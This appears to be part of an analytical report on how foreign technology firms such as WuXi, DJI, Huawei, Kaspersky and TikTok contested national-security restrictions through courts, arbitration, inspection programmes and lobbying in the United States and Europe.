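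Ropes & Gray (2026) set out the report's basic factual errors. The report said a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32 per cent of WuXi through a fund, but that figure was the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi. The fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the company. The alleged research partnerships with defence universities were drug studies that listed WuXi as an outside laboratory. The alleged link to the army was a study at a military hospital, on which a WuXi subsidiary was the outside laboratory for a European drug company. On 7 August, eight weeks after the suit was filed, Boasberg issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a measure while the case continues.

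To get such an order, a firm must have a good argument and show harm that a later victory could not repair. WuXi earned about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue from American customers, and some of them cancelled contracts within weeks of the listing.

WuXi had been talking to the Pentagon for almost two years. It briefed officials in August 2024 and answered their written questions. When it met them again in November 2025, it was unaware that the deputy secretary had already told Congress the company belonged on the list. WuXi denied any state ownership at that meeting, but it did not know about the 5.32 per cent figure, so it could not point out the mistake. The errors Boasberg identified came from a web posting and public records of clinical studies, not secret intelligence, and the Pentagon could have shown WuXi those sources at either meeting.

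The government's record can also be weak in cases that don't involve Chinese companies. The order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) calls the record in that case "slim".

### When the reasons themselves are secret

DJI's appeal came closest to challenging secrecy directly. The Pentagon's December 2024 report on the company had a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base", but the department blacked out every word under the heading. Officials sent the full version to the district court for ex parte, in camera review, meaning the judge could read it privately but DJI could not. Judge Friedman upheld the finding without reading the full version, relying on other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers.

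The D.C. Circuit reversed the district judge on this point. Nobody outside the department knew why it believed that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and its reasons might have been unrelated to the facts its lawyers were now citing. A court cannot approve reasons it has not seen, or supply its own. DJI lost on the other disputed finding, that it received help from the Chinese state, because a news article about its subsidies was sufficient evidence.

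The ruling requires a judge to look at the Pentagon's reasons before relying on them, but it does not require the Pentagon to reveal them to DJI, so it helps the company less than it might seem to. Friedman may now read the secret section and uphold the listing. He may also decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it. *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) reports that one of those lawyers has a top-secret clearance. If Friedman lets him read the section, DJI will have gained access that no other firm discussed here got from a court.

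Derek Shaffer, who argued DJI's appeal, told Todd that guessing at the government's reasons was "tough". He looked for clues in the unclassified record and otherwise relied on arguments about procedure. When the judges asked him what "contributing" to the defence industry meant, he declined to offer a definition because it was the Pentagon's job to have one.

### The outcomes compared

The months in the table below run from a firm's first filing to its first injunction or, if it won none, to the last major ruling.

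| Firm | Measure | Main ground | Result | Months | What the firm finally obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls | Order to sell wind farms, 2012 | Due process | Won on appeal, 2014 | 22 | Unclassified file, then a settlement |
| Kaspersky | Federal bans, 2017 | Attainder | Lost, 2018 | 11 | No relief |
| Huawei | Section 889, 2018 | Attainder | Lost, 2020 | 11 | No relief |
| Huawei | FCC subsidy rule, 2019 | Agency powers | Lost, 2021 | 18 | No relief |
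| TikTok | Emergency orders, 2020 | Agency powers | Injunction, 2020 | Under 1 | Orders withdrawn |
| Xiaomi | Military list, 2021 | Thin record | Injunction, 2021 | 1.5 | Removal from the list |
| Luokung | Military list, 2021 | Thin record | Injunction, 2021 | 2 | Left off the new list |
| China Telecom | Loss of licence, 2021 | Procedure and record | Lost, 2022 | 13 | No relief |
| TikTok | Sale-or-ban act, 2024 | Free speech | Lost, 2025 | 8 | No relief from the courts |
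| Hesai | Military list, 2024 | Due process | Won on appeal, 2026 | 27 | Right to notice; still listed |
| DJI | Military list, 2025 | Missing reasons | Won in part, 2026 | 22 | New review; still listed |
| WuXi | Military list, 2026 | Thin record | Injunction, 2026 | 2 | Removal; relisting possible |

Seven of these twelve challenges succeeded at least in part. That rate is a poor guide to a firm's chances, because these are well-known rulings rather than a random sample, and companies with hopeless cases tend not to sue.

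The usual generalisation is that firms win when an agency exceeded its powers or had weak evidence on file, and rarely by attacking secrecy. The cases in the table mostly fit this pattern. The four wins on those grounds were the fastest, and each either removed the restriction or led the government to drop it. Ralls and Hesai are partial exceptions because they won on procedure, without showing that the government was wrong about anything. But the procedural rights they won cover only unclassified evidence, and no firm in the table got to read the classified evidence against it by going to court.

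Who imposed the restriction matters at least as much. Every challenge to an act of Congress failed, while seven of the nine challenges to the executive branch had some success. An agency has to stay within its statute and defend the reasons in its file, and Congress doesn't have to do either. The government can also turn a dispute over executive action into one over an act of Congress by passing a law. Kaspersky's complaint about the directive and TikTok's 2020 argument no longer helped them once Congress had legislated.

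### What a losing suit can still buy

Filing a lawsuit does not stop a restriction from taking effect unless a judge suspends the restriction. Section 889 began to apply to agencies five months after Huawei sued, and the D.C. Circuit refused to pause China Telecom's loss of its licence. TikTok's 2024 case moved so quickly that it ended before the deadline the company was trying to escape. TikTok gained far more from its early win in 2020. After the first injunction, it operated in the United States for more than three and a half years before Congress passed the act, and it kept adding users.

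Disclosure is a more reliable benefit of suing. In May 2026 WuXi asked for the Pentagon's reasoning under the Freedom of Information Act, and the department replied only that it would miss the legal deadline. WuXi's suit produced the internal report within weeks. Even if Boasberg had then refused the injunction, WuXi would have learned about the 5.32 per cent mistake and could have shown it to its customers. Ralls also got its documents by suing, although it had to appeal.

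A court case also lets a firm answer the accusation in public. Shaffer said that DJI has to explain "over and over" to customers, including American emergency services, why it thinks the listing is wrong. It can now tell them that an appeals court found no public reason for one of the Pentagon's central claims. Shaffer has an interest in talking up the result, and DJI remains listed, but the ruling is still more useful to a salesperson than the company's own denial. A clear defeat can instead help supporters of the restriction. After Kaspersky lost, they could point to a unanimous appeals court that had called the federal ban reasonable.

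The effect on bargaining is harder to predict. Xiaomi negotiated its removal after the injunction, when the Pentagon had good reason to expect to lose. Hesai seemed to be heading for the same outcome in 2024. Government lawyers had concluded that they could not win, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. The Pentagon took Hesai off the list that October. James Tysse, Hesai's lawyer, told Todd that his team had been "briefly elated, and then crushed", because the Pentagon put the company back within hours, with more evidence and several new grounds.

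Hesai's suit had exposed weaknesses in the Pentagon's case in time for the Pentagon to fix them. DJI has a similar problem. Its June 2026 listing is based on different reasons under the broader law, so even a complete victory over the January 2025 listing would leave it on the list (Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*). DJI is separately fighting an FCC decision that it says stops it from selling new products in the United States (National Law Review's *DJI vs. the FCC*, 2026).

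WuXi's victory has the same weakness. The Pentagon had taken the company off the list by late November 2026 but reserved the right to put it back, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). Boasberg had said it could do so if its justification described the evidence accurately. The White House budget office can also restrict WuXi under a separate biotechnology law without using the Pentagon's list, and the office's first list of companies is due by 18 December.

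## How have courts outside the United States handled such challenges?

Huawei lost in Sweden and Kaspersky lost in Germany, because the judges largely accepted the authorities' view of the risk. Other firms have done better. An Iranian bank beat the British Treasury after a partly secret hearing, TikTok got Canada to reconsider an order closing its business there, and a Danish network operator won compensation for the Huawei equipment it had to remove. The EU's top court has not yet ruled on a 5G ban.

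### Sweden and Germany

In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator, PTS, set conditions for companies that wanted to bid for 5G frequencies. Bidders could not use Huawei or ZTE products in new equipment for a network's central functions, and they had until 1 January 2025 to remove any already in use there. PTS had consulted the Swedish Security Service and the armed forces.

Huawei sued after the Swedish telecom regulator, PTS, made a ban on Huawei equipment a condition of its 5G spectrum auction. In November 2020 a Stockholm court suspended the conditions, so PTS postponed the auction. An appeals court lifted the suspension in December, and the auction went ahead in January 2021 with the ban in place.

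The Stockholm court then upheld the ban in June 2021. It gave great weight to the assessment of the Security Service and the armed forces, reasoning that only the two together had a full picture of the threats to Sweden. Huawei appealed and lost again in June 2022, as CursDeGuvernare's *17 CEO ai unor companii de telecomunicații europene avertizează Comisia* notes.

This reasoning is hard for a firm to rebut. Huawei could offer evidence about its own equipment, but not about everything else the security services knew. The approach also gives a judge little reason to check individual facts. The American judge in WuXi's case found the Pentagon's mistakes by comparing its report with the sources. A court that mainly trusts the services' overall view would probably miss such errors.

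On 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. The advice wasn't binding, but such a warning can drive away many of a security company's customers. Kaspersky asked a court in Cologne to stop the warning, but lost on 1 April and lost its appeal on 28 April.

German law lets the BSI issue a warning if there are sufficient indications that a security gap in a product creates a danger, so the agency did not have to prove that anyone had misused the software. Kaspersky argued that the BSI had found no technical flaw and had acted for political reasons. The courts interpreted "security gap" more broadly. They reasoned that antivirus software has so much access that it protects people only if they can trust its maker. The judges thought that Russia's war, and the Russian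 state's power over companies based there, gave enough reason to doubt that Kaspersky could be trusted.

On this reading, a firm can have a security gap even if its code has no faults, and a software update can't close that gap. The BSI also had little need for secret evidence, since its reasons were public knowledge. Kaspersky then went to the Constitutional Court, which refused in June to hear the complaint because the company had not yet finished its case in the ordinary courts.

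### The Estonian case and the EU Court of Justice

Elisa Eesti, one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile operators, used Ericsson and Nokia equipment in its core network and Huawei equipment in its radio network. In 2022 it applied for permission to use the Huawei equipment. The authorities permitted this only until the end of 2025 for 5G and the end of 2029 for older networks.

Estonia restricted Elisa's use of Huawei equipment mainly because of who made it, rather than because of particular components, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. Estonian law lists twelve criteria for judging a supplier, and several concern only the supplier's home country, such as whether that country has carried out cyber-attacks on EU members. Elisa sued on 1 December 2022, according to COBALT's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*.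 The company argued that officials had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was or what damage it might do.

The Tallinn court asked the EU Court of Justice how EU law applied. On 19 March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the judges, in a non-binding opinion, that EU countries could exclude equipment because of who made it. But the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) adds that a general suspicion is not enough, and that national courts must be able to review the decision.

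Ćapeta wants governments to assess whether the risks from the foreign state "are projected onto the manufacturer", and from there onto the specific hardware and software, according to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Indicates That Communications Network Operators Can Lawfully Be Required* (2026). Governments would also have to consider what the equipment is for. These requirements would partly answer the objection that the argument about foreign compulsion applies to every company from China or Russia.

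She was more cautious about what judges can do with secret evidence. According to MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, she thought the EU courts could not assess the risk from a manufacturer because that takes deep technical and political knowledge. Officials would still have to give a national court reasonable explanations, and the court could use special methods to examine sensitive information where necessary. She did not say how much of that information the operator should see.

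The test may also be fairly easy to pass. Ćapeta let Estonia rely on risk assessments that EU bodies had already published, so Estonia might not need to produce any intelligence. Covington notes that Ćapeta broadly approved of the level of detail Estonia's system requires. Elisa could therefore persuade the Court to adopt a stricter test and still lose its case in Tallinn.

The EU Court had not ruled on Elisa's case by September 2026, when Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* described the judgment as forthcoming. In Romania, four Huawei companies sued in April 2024 after the government refused to authorise their 5G equipment on the advice of the country's defence council. They said the decision was not based on an objective assessment or specific findings about Huawei. On 1 July 2026 the Bucharest Court of Appeal suspended their case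 until the EU Court rules on Elisa's (Moise, 2026, *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*). Huawei also sued in Portugal in 2023, after a security committee moved against 5G suppliers from outside the EU, NATO and the OECD. The status of that case is unclear.

### The right to know the grounds

EU judges have said more about disclosure in other kinds of cases. In *ZZ*, a 2013 judgment about a man Britain had refused to admit, the Court of Justice held that a government must tell the person at least the essence of the grounds against him. The government may withhold the evidence itself where security strictly requires it.

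Hungary has tested this rule in its treatment of foreign residents. Under the system Matevžič (2026) describes in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, the security agencies' opinion binds the immigration authority, but neither the authority nor the resident learns the reasons. Hungary considered this fair because a judge could read the classified file. Matevžič, a lawyer at a group that has long fought the system, argues that a judge's access does not help the resident challenge the allegations. She presents the EU Court's judgment in *Bukla* as the latest to reinforce the right to know.

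The EU Court of Justice has protected companies in a similar way. In 2010 the EU froze the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian electrical company, for allegedly installing equipment at a secret nuclear site, which Fulmen denied. The EU governments refused to show the judges any evidence, saying that it came from confidential sources. In November 2013 the Court held that when evidence is withheld, judges must decide on the material they have been given. Fulmen won because none of that material supported the accusation.

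This gives a government a reason to disclose at least a summary to the judge, because it may otherwise lose. It would not have helped Kaspersky in Germany, where the authorities could make their case in public. Nobody has yet established that a telecoms supplier is entitled to as much disclosure as a person facing expulsion or a company with frozen assets.

### Hearings with special advocates

British courts can use a closed material procedure, in which the judge considers secret evidence in the absence of the other party and its lawyers. A special advocate, an independent lawyer with a security clearance, represents that party's interests in the closed part of the case. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases and extended the procedure to most civil claims in 2013.

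In a company's case, the government might give the company only the open evidence, and give the judge and the special advocate both the open and the closed evidence. Before reading the closed evidence, the special advocate can talk freely with the company and collect its records and its account of events. After reading it, the advocate may not discuss the case with the company without the judge's permission. The company can still send the advocate written messages, but it has to guess what would be useful.

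The special advocate first argues that the government should disclose more, for example because a supposed secret is already in the press. At the main hearing, the company's own lawyers question witnesses in open court and then leave the room. The special advocate stays to cross-examine officials on the closed evidence. The judge may then write an open judgment and a closed one. The company can read only the open one, so it may lose for reasons it never learns.

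In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, alleging that the bank had helped to finance Iran's nuclear programme. The bank challenged the order and lost in two courts, and the first judge wrote a closed judgment alongside his open one. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the government insisted that the justices had to read the closed judgment. They reluctantly agreed, and sat in secret for the first time in the court's history.

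Lord Neuberger, the court's president, said afterwards that nothing in the closed judgment could have affected the court's reasoning on the appeal. The bank won that June, nearly four years after the order. A majority held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before acting, and had given no good reason for singling it out when other Iranian banks posed much the same problem. TikTok complained unsuccessfully of similar treatment in the United States.

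The bank won this case on arguments made in open court, not because of the special advocates. The case suggests that a government can overstate the importance of its secret evidence, and a judge has to read the evidence to find that out.

### TikTok in Canada

On 6 November 2024 the Canadian government, citing national security, ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian company. It made the order under the Investment Canada Act, which lets ministers review foreign-owned businesses. The order did not block the app, which TikTok says has more than 14 million monthly users in Canada.

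TikTok challenged the order in the Federal Court. On 21 January 2026, Judge Russel Zinn set the order aside and sent the matter back to the industry minister, Mélanie Joly. The South China Morning Post's *Canada court overturns government order to shut down TikTok’s operations* reports that he gave no reasons, though he had little need to, because both sides had asked him to set the order aside. Two days earlier, the government had told the court that it had agreed with TikTok to drop the order and start a new national security review, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa’s shutdown order for TikTok* (2026).

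No judge ruled on the government's evidence in the TikTok case, although headlines about a court overturning the order make it sound as if one ruled against it. TikTok had kept its Canadian offices for more than fourteen months after the order, and it could keep them during the new review. It also got another chance to persuade the minister. Cassels' *More Time on the Clock for TikTok* (2026) suggests that the agreement may lead to a more cooperative relationship. Officials may also have seen weaknesses in their first decision and wanted to write a better one.

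### Investment arbitration

A foreign company can sometimes avoid the local courts, because many countries have signed treaties that protect each other's investors and let them bring a claim before a panel of arbitrators. If the state has broken the treaty, the arbitrators normally award money and leave the restriction in place.

Huawei began a treaty claim against Sweden on 7 January 2022, while its Swedish appeal was still running. The claim relied on a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden, according to the International Arbitration Database's *Huawei v Sweden*. Huawei said its exclusion from 5G had "significantly harmed" its investment in the country, in a statement carried by Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban* (2022).

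Sweden asked the arbitrators to consider its objections to Huawei's claim in a separate stage before the main dispute. They refused in April 2023 because the objections were too closely tied to that dispute (Law360, *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim*, 2023). The hearing ran from 25 November to 5 December 2024. Six days later, the arbitrators issued *Procedural Order No. 8* (ICSID, 2024) on the steps after the hearing. It is unclear whether they have since decided the case.

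Arbitrators can't force a state to hand over classified documents. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many panels use as a guide, let arbitrators excuse a state from producing such documents, but also let them draw conclusions against a side that withholds evidence without a good explanation. A state that relies on secret intelligence may therefore have to choose between revealing some of it and risking an order to pay damages.

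### Customers who sue

Network operators have an easier claim to make than Huawei does. They can accept the government's judgment that Huawei's equipment is a security risk and ask the government to pay for removing it, so the secret evidence may never come up.

In June 2026 a court in Copenhagen ordered the Danish state to pay about $12 million to TDC NET, an operator that had used Huawei equipment since 2011. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026) reports that the court thought the removal of this equipment went beyond regulation and entitled the company to damages.

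Ćapeta took a less generous view in the Estonian case. She considered the order a limit on the use of property, because Elisa could keep using its equipment until the deadlines. A state does not usually have to pay for such a limit, but she made an exception for a disproportionately heavy burden. The Estonian court would have to ask whether Elisa had enough time to adapt, counting from when the government first proposed the law, and whether a prudent operator would have foreseen the risk. An operator that kept buying Huawei equipment after the warnings began would have a weaker claim under that test.

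A lot of money could depend on the Court's answer. The EU is considering a law that would give operators three years to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers. CursDeGuvernare reports that the heads of 17 European telecoms companies estimate that replacing it would cost up to €40 billion, though they have an interest in a high estimate.

The United States promised to pay smaller operators to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but Congress initially set aside only about $2 billion, and operators applied for more than $5 billion. They received only part of their costs until a 2024 law supplied the remaining $3 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Small Carriers Suing for $430 Million in Rip and Replace Money*.

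One of them, SI Wireless, sued for $157 million in June 2025, claiming the government had broken an agreement to pay for removing the company's Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SI Wireless Seeks $157 Million for Removing Huawei Equipment* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Equipment Removal Lawsuit Gets Tossed by Claims Court* (2026) reports that Judge Eric Bruggink of the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case on 13 May 2026, ruling that communications law sends such disputes to a different court. He did not decide whether the government owed the money.

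## Does offering inspection or safeguards satisfy a government?

Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok all let outsiders inspect their software, but each still faced a ban or forced sale. Firms make such offers hoping for a mitigation agreement, in which a firm accepts negotiated security safeguards instead of a ban or forced sale. Huawei had something close to one in Britain for almost ten years. Kaspersky and TikTok never reached such an agreement with the US government, though both adopted some safeguards anyway.

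### Huawei's evaluation centre

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, which raised doubts about whether its staff would be honest about their employer's products.

The British government required staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) to hold the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and three recruits who failed the vetting in 2017 had to leave. GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre's work. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. It found only minor problems, such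 as missing records of who had approved a plan, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

The centre, the NCSC and the network operators chose which products to inspect, starting with the riskiest, and aimed to cover every relevant one at least once every two years. Huawei's headquarters then sent the source code, and engineers searched it for flaws, which they reported to the operators, the NCSC and Huawei's developers. The centre completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018. By the end of 2018 it had 38 staff, and its budget was 60 per cent higher than the year before, partly because it had moved to a larger building.

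The engineers also had to check that the source code they were reading matched the software in Huawei's products. Network equipment runs a binary, a machine-readable program that software tools build from source code. If Huawei had shown the centre clean source code but shipped a binary built from something else, the inspection would have been worthless. The engineers therefore tried to build products themselves and compare the results with the versions Huawei sold.

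By mid-2018, the engineers had managed to build only one of the four products in a trial repeatedly, and no British operator could use that version. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes this to a disorderly process. Huawei built its software on virtual machines cluttered with leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could produce different binaries from the same source. As a result, nobody could be confident that the code the centre had read was the code running in British networks.

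The inspectors found many problems in the code they did read. One version of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies, but it still contained code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, and the board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

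The HCSEC Oversight Board's verdict on Huawei got worse over time. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board advised the government that the risks from Huawei had been dealt with sufficiently. In 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", and in 2019 it repeated this and said Huawei had made no material progress. It had asked the company for a plan to repair the base station software and extended the deadline by one week and then by four more, but had not received a plan it could accept. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering worldwide. The board replied that this was only a proposed budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified.

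### Why inspection produced evidence against Huawei

Inspectors can find faults in a large program, but they can't prove that it has none. So after eight years of inspections, Huawei had a long public list of its faults and no certificate that its equipment was safe. Britain had no comparable inspection centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so the reports could not show how much worse Huawei's software was than its rivals'.

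The board also published its full assessment, with no confidential annex, and other governments could use it. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the 2019 findings gave American officials technical detail to support their concerns. Yet the NCSC had said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the faults. Huawei had opened its code partly to answer suspicions about China, but the inspectors' findings gave its critics a different argument, that its engineering was poor.

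TikTok's negotiations had a similar effect. The D.C. Circuit quoted the company's own statement that, under its proposal, ByteDance would "remain completely in control of developing the Source Code."

The British arrangement continued despite the engineering faults. The NCSC argued in 2019 that finding so many problems showed the system was working, and it changed its advice only after the American sanctions of 2020. The 2019 report helps explain why the sanctions mattered. The centre could give even limited assurance only because it knew the faults in Huawei's existing equipment well, and the board expected new equipment to be harder to manage. Much of what the engineers had learned would not have applied to products with different chips.

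### Kaspersky's transparency programme

Kaspersky launched its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, about six weeks after the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its products. The company offered to let governments and business customers examine its source code, software updates and threat-detection rules. It opened a centre for these reviews in Zurich in November 2018, and others later. It also began moving some customers' data storage and processing from Russia to Switzerland, starting with European users. By 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Swiss servers handled the threat-related data Kaspersky received from North America.

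These measures were sensible answers to the public accusations. A reviewer might find a backdoor in the software, and data on a Swiss server is harder for Russian officials to intercept than data in Moscow. But Kaspersky chose the measures itself, and the United States had not agreed to accept them.

In January 2024, Kaspersky offered the Commerce Department safeguards that included changes to its US operations and staffing. The department replied that these would do little unless the US business cut its ties with the rest of the company, because employees in Russia would still have technical access to customers' systems. This objection also weakens the case for the Swiss move, since the location of a server matters less if an engineer in Moscow can log in to it.

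Kaspersky argued that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify anyone. The department answered that this limit depended on internal policies, which the company's leaders could change at any time and its engineers could get around by designing weaknesses into the software.

The department's best argument was that Kaspersky could do harm without changing its code, so no code review would catch it. The company could obey a Russian order to hold back an update, as officials had warned in 2017. It also knew which devices ran which software and often learned of flaws before the public did, so it could tell Russian hackers which computers to attack and how.

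The department went too far when it objected that none of the proposals for protecting data was "completely effective", since no security measure is, and the British government had accepted some risk from Huawei for years. But the department also gave specific reasons for rejecting each proposal, and the ones about staff in Russia and withheld updates are hard to answer. It's unclear whether any proposal deserved more credit, because the details are in the confidential appendix to the decision.

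### TikTok and Project Texas

TikTok's plan, Project Texas, was the most ambitious of the three. ByteDance developed it around 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump signs order saying TikTok sale meets US requirements* (2025). Under the plan, Oracle, a US software company, would store all American users' data on its servers and, with another outside firm, check the app's source code for signs of manipulation.

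In August 2022 TikTok sent US officials its final draft of a mitigation agreement based on this plan. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would handle American users' data and keep the platform secure, and the government could veto its key managers. The draft strictly limited ByteDance's access to protected data, such as names and passwords, but let it receive public data and a third category of exceptions, which included data users had agreed to share.

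Oracle would inspect the source code, including the algorithm that chooses which videos people see, and would have to finish its initial review within 180 days. If TikTok broke the rules on protected data or released code that Oracle had not reviewed, the government could order TikTok to shut down the platform temporarily, a power TikTok called a "kill switch".

TikTok carried out parts of the plan without waiting for an agreement. It set up the subsidiary, moved the American version of the app to Oracle's cloud and gave Oracle access to the source code. In the petition that opened its 2024 lawsuit, TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on these protections.

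Officials rejected the draft mainly because some American data would still go to China and ByteDance would still have a say in running the US business. They didn't trust ByteDance to keep its promises, and thought they lacked the staff and access to detect violations. They expected employees of the new subsidiary to give in to Chinese pressure even if they knew where it came from. They also considered the kill switch too narrow, because it would not let the government shut TikTok down based on its own intelligence.

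After long talks with Oracle, the government doubted that even a company of Oracle's size could review TikTok's code adequately. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that backed the government in court, says that earlier security audits stalled because TikTok had so much code. Officials also said that China could exploit the app's commercial features even if Oracle checked every line.

TikTok asked the D.C. Circuit to treat its draft agreement as a milder alternative to a forced sale. The judges refused in December 2024. They saw the disputes about Oracle, the subsidiary and the kill switch as disagreements about judgment rather than fact, and deferred to the government's view. They said the result would be the same even if they accepted TikTok's version of every disputed fact. They also noted that officials had spent more than two years in talks, with dozens of meetings and scores of drafts.

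The judges also thought the kill switch would raise free speech problems of its own, because it would involve the government in the daily running of a major platform. Officials wanted broader power to stop the app, but TikTok could not have offered it without making those problems worse.

Aaronson, Edgar and Klein (2024) told the Supreme Court in *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* that TikTok's draft security agreement would have reduced the risks through unprecedented safeguards. Goldman, in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, thought the appeals court had accepted the government's security concerns too readily for a court that claimed to apply strict scrutiny. He has a point, since the court let the government reject a detailed proposal largely because officials did not trust the company that made it, and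 no technical evidence from TikTok could have changed that. But trust was a real issue because the agreement would have depended on ByteDance obeying rules that officials could not fully monitor.

### What a safeguard can answer

A safeguard works only against a particular danger. Reading the code may reveal a hidden way into a system, and storing data locally makes it harder to intercept abroad. Neither would help much if the government had a secret report that one of the firm's engineers was working for a foreign intelligence service. Removing the engineer might be the right response, and would cost far less than building a data centre. A firm that can't see the report has to guess what the danger is, and may spend a lot on a safeguard that doesn't address it.

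Secrecy only partly explains why offers of inspection and safeguards failed. Kaspersky designed its transparency programme in 2017 without access to the classified annex. But Huawei's British inspectors told it exactly what was wrong with its software, and it still did not fix the problems to their satisfaction. TikTok also had a good idea of what worried American officials, though they never showed it their classified evidence. It counted at least 14 meetings or calls with them, and 15 email exchanges in which they asked about its operations and the draft agreement.

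The bigger difficulty is that inspection can show what a program does today, but not how a company would respond to a future order from its home government. Frequent updates make this worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Kaspersky could make daily changes to the signals its software looks for, so a reviewer who approved the product might know little about what it was searching for a few days later. Even an inspector who read every update could not tell what employees might do with information they already had.

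A change of ownership or control deals with this more directly, which is why American officials kept asking for one. When President Trump approved a sale of TikTok's US business in 2025, Oracle stayed on as its security provider, but ByteDance's share fell below 20 per cent, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The government seems to have accepted Oracle's checks alongside a sale but not instead of one. But a different president made that decision, so the new ownership may not be the only reason for it.

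Safeguards should be more likely to satisfy a government when it is worried about what a product can do, because officials can test whether they work. The safeguards Anthropic added to its AI models in 2026 addressed this kind of worry.

### Whether the offers bought time

Defenders of these programmes can argue that a firm benefits even if the government eventually says no, because it keeps selling in the meantime. The dates seem to support this at first.

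| Firm | Offer | Later restriction | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Evaluation centre, November 2010 | British 5G ban, July 2020 | 9 years 8 months |
| Kaspersky | Transparency programme, October 2017 | US sales ban, June 2024 | 6 years 8 months |
| Kaspersky | Safeguards offered to Commerce, January 2024 | US sales ban, June 2024 | 5 months |
| TikTok | Final draft agreement, August 2022 | Sale-or-ban act, April 2024 | 1 year 8 months |

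The six years and eight months between the start of Kaspersky's transparency programme and the sales ban are weak evidence that the programme delayed the ban. The rules behind the ban cover only transactions from January 2021 onwards, so Commerce could not have used them during the programme's first three years. The Justice Department did not refer the company until August 2021. Kaspersky's January 2024 offer probably gained it very little time, because Commerce had already proposed the ban and had to let the company respond.

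TikTok gained more than the table shows, because the talks delayed a forced sale. In August 2020 Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, separately from the app store ban that judges blocked that autumn. ByteDance and TikTok challenged the order in court, and in February 2021 the D.C. Circuit paused the case at both sides' request so that they could negotiate safeguards. The prospect of safeguards wasn't the only reason for the pause, since the new Biden administration also wanted time to review the matter. The government never enforced the order, and TikTok kept its American business until Congress acted more than three years later.

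Huawei's experience in Britain is the best evidence that offering inspection can help a firm. Australia and the United States both restricted its equipment in August 2018, while Britain let operators keep buying it for two more years. British officials repeatedly described Huawei's evaluation centre as part of how they managed the risk, so the centre very likely helped to keep the market open. Even the 2020 ban let operators keep the 5G equipment they already had until the end of 2027, and the centre's oversight board was still publishing reports in 2021.

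There is less evidence that these programmes protected sales in other countries. Huawei's British centre did not prevent bans in Australia or Sweden, and its published findings may have made other governments more suspicious. Germany warned the public against Kaspersky's antivirus software in March 2022, more than three years after the company opened its Zurich centre. Kaspersky could still sell in Germany and many other countries, but most of those governments had never proposed a ban. Its Swiss servers and code reviews may have reassured some customers who were free to choose.

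## Can lobbying and bargaining undo a restriction?

TikTok lost in Congress and in the Supreme Court, but Americans still use it. President Trump declined to enforce the law against it for a year, and its owner, ByteDance, then kept a minority stake in a new company that took over most of the American business. ZTE negotiated an end to a crippling US ban in 2018. Huawei lobbied for years in the United States and Europe but never recovered its place in American networks.

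### What TikTok spent

US law requires companies to report their spending on federal lobbying. Daily Dot's *TikTok marks biggest lobbying year ever* gives ByteDance's totals from these filings up to 2024. The 2025 figure comes from an advocacy group's report that the news site Raw Story cites.

| Year | ByteDance's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.58 million |
| 2021 | $4.74 million |
| 2022 | $4.94 million |
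| 2023 | $8.74 million |
| 2024 | $10.36 million |
| 2025 | $8.3 million |

The company also hired people with political contacts. According to Global Business Journalism, its 47 lobbyists, more than double the number it had in 2019, included David Urban, a senior adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign.

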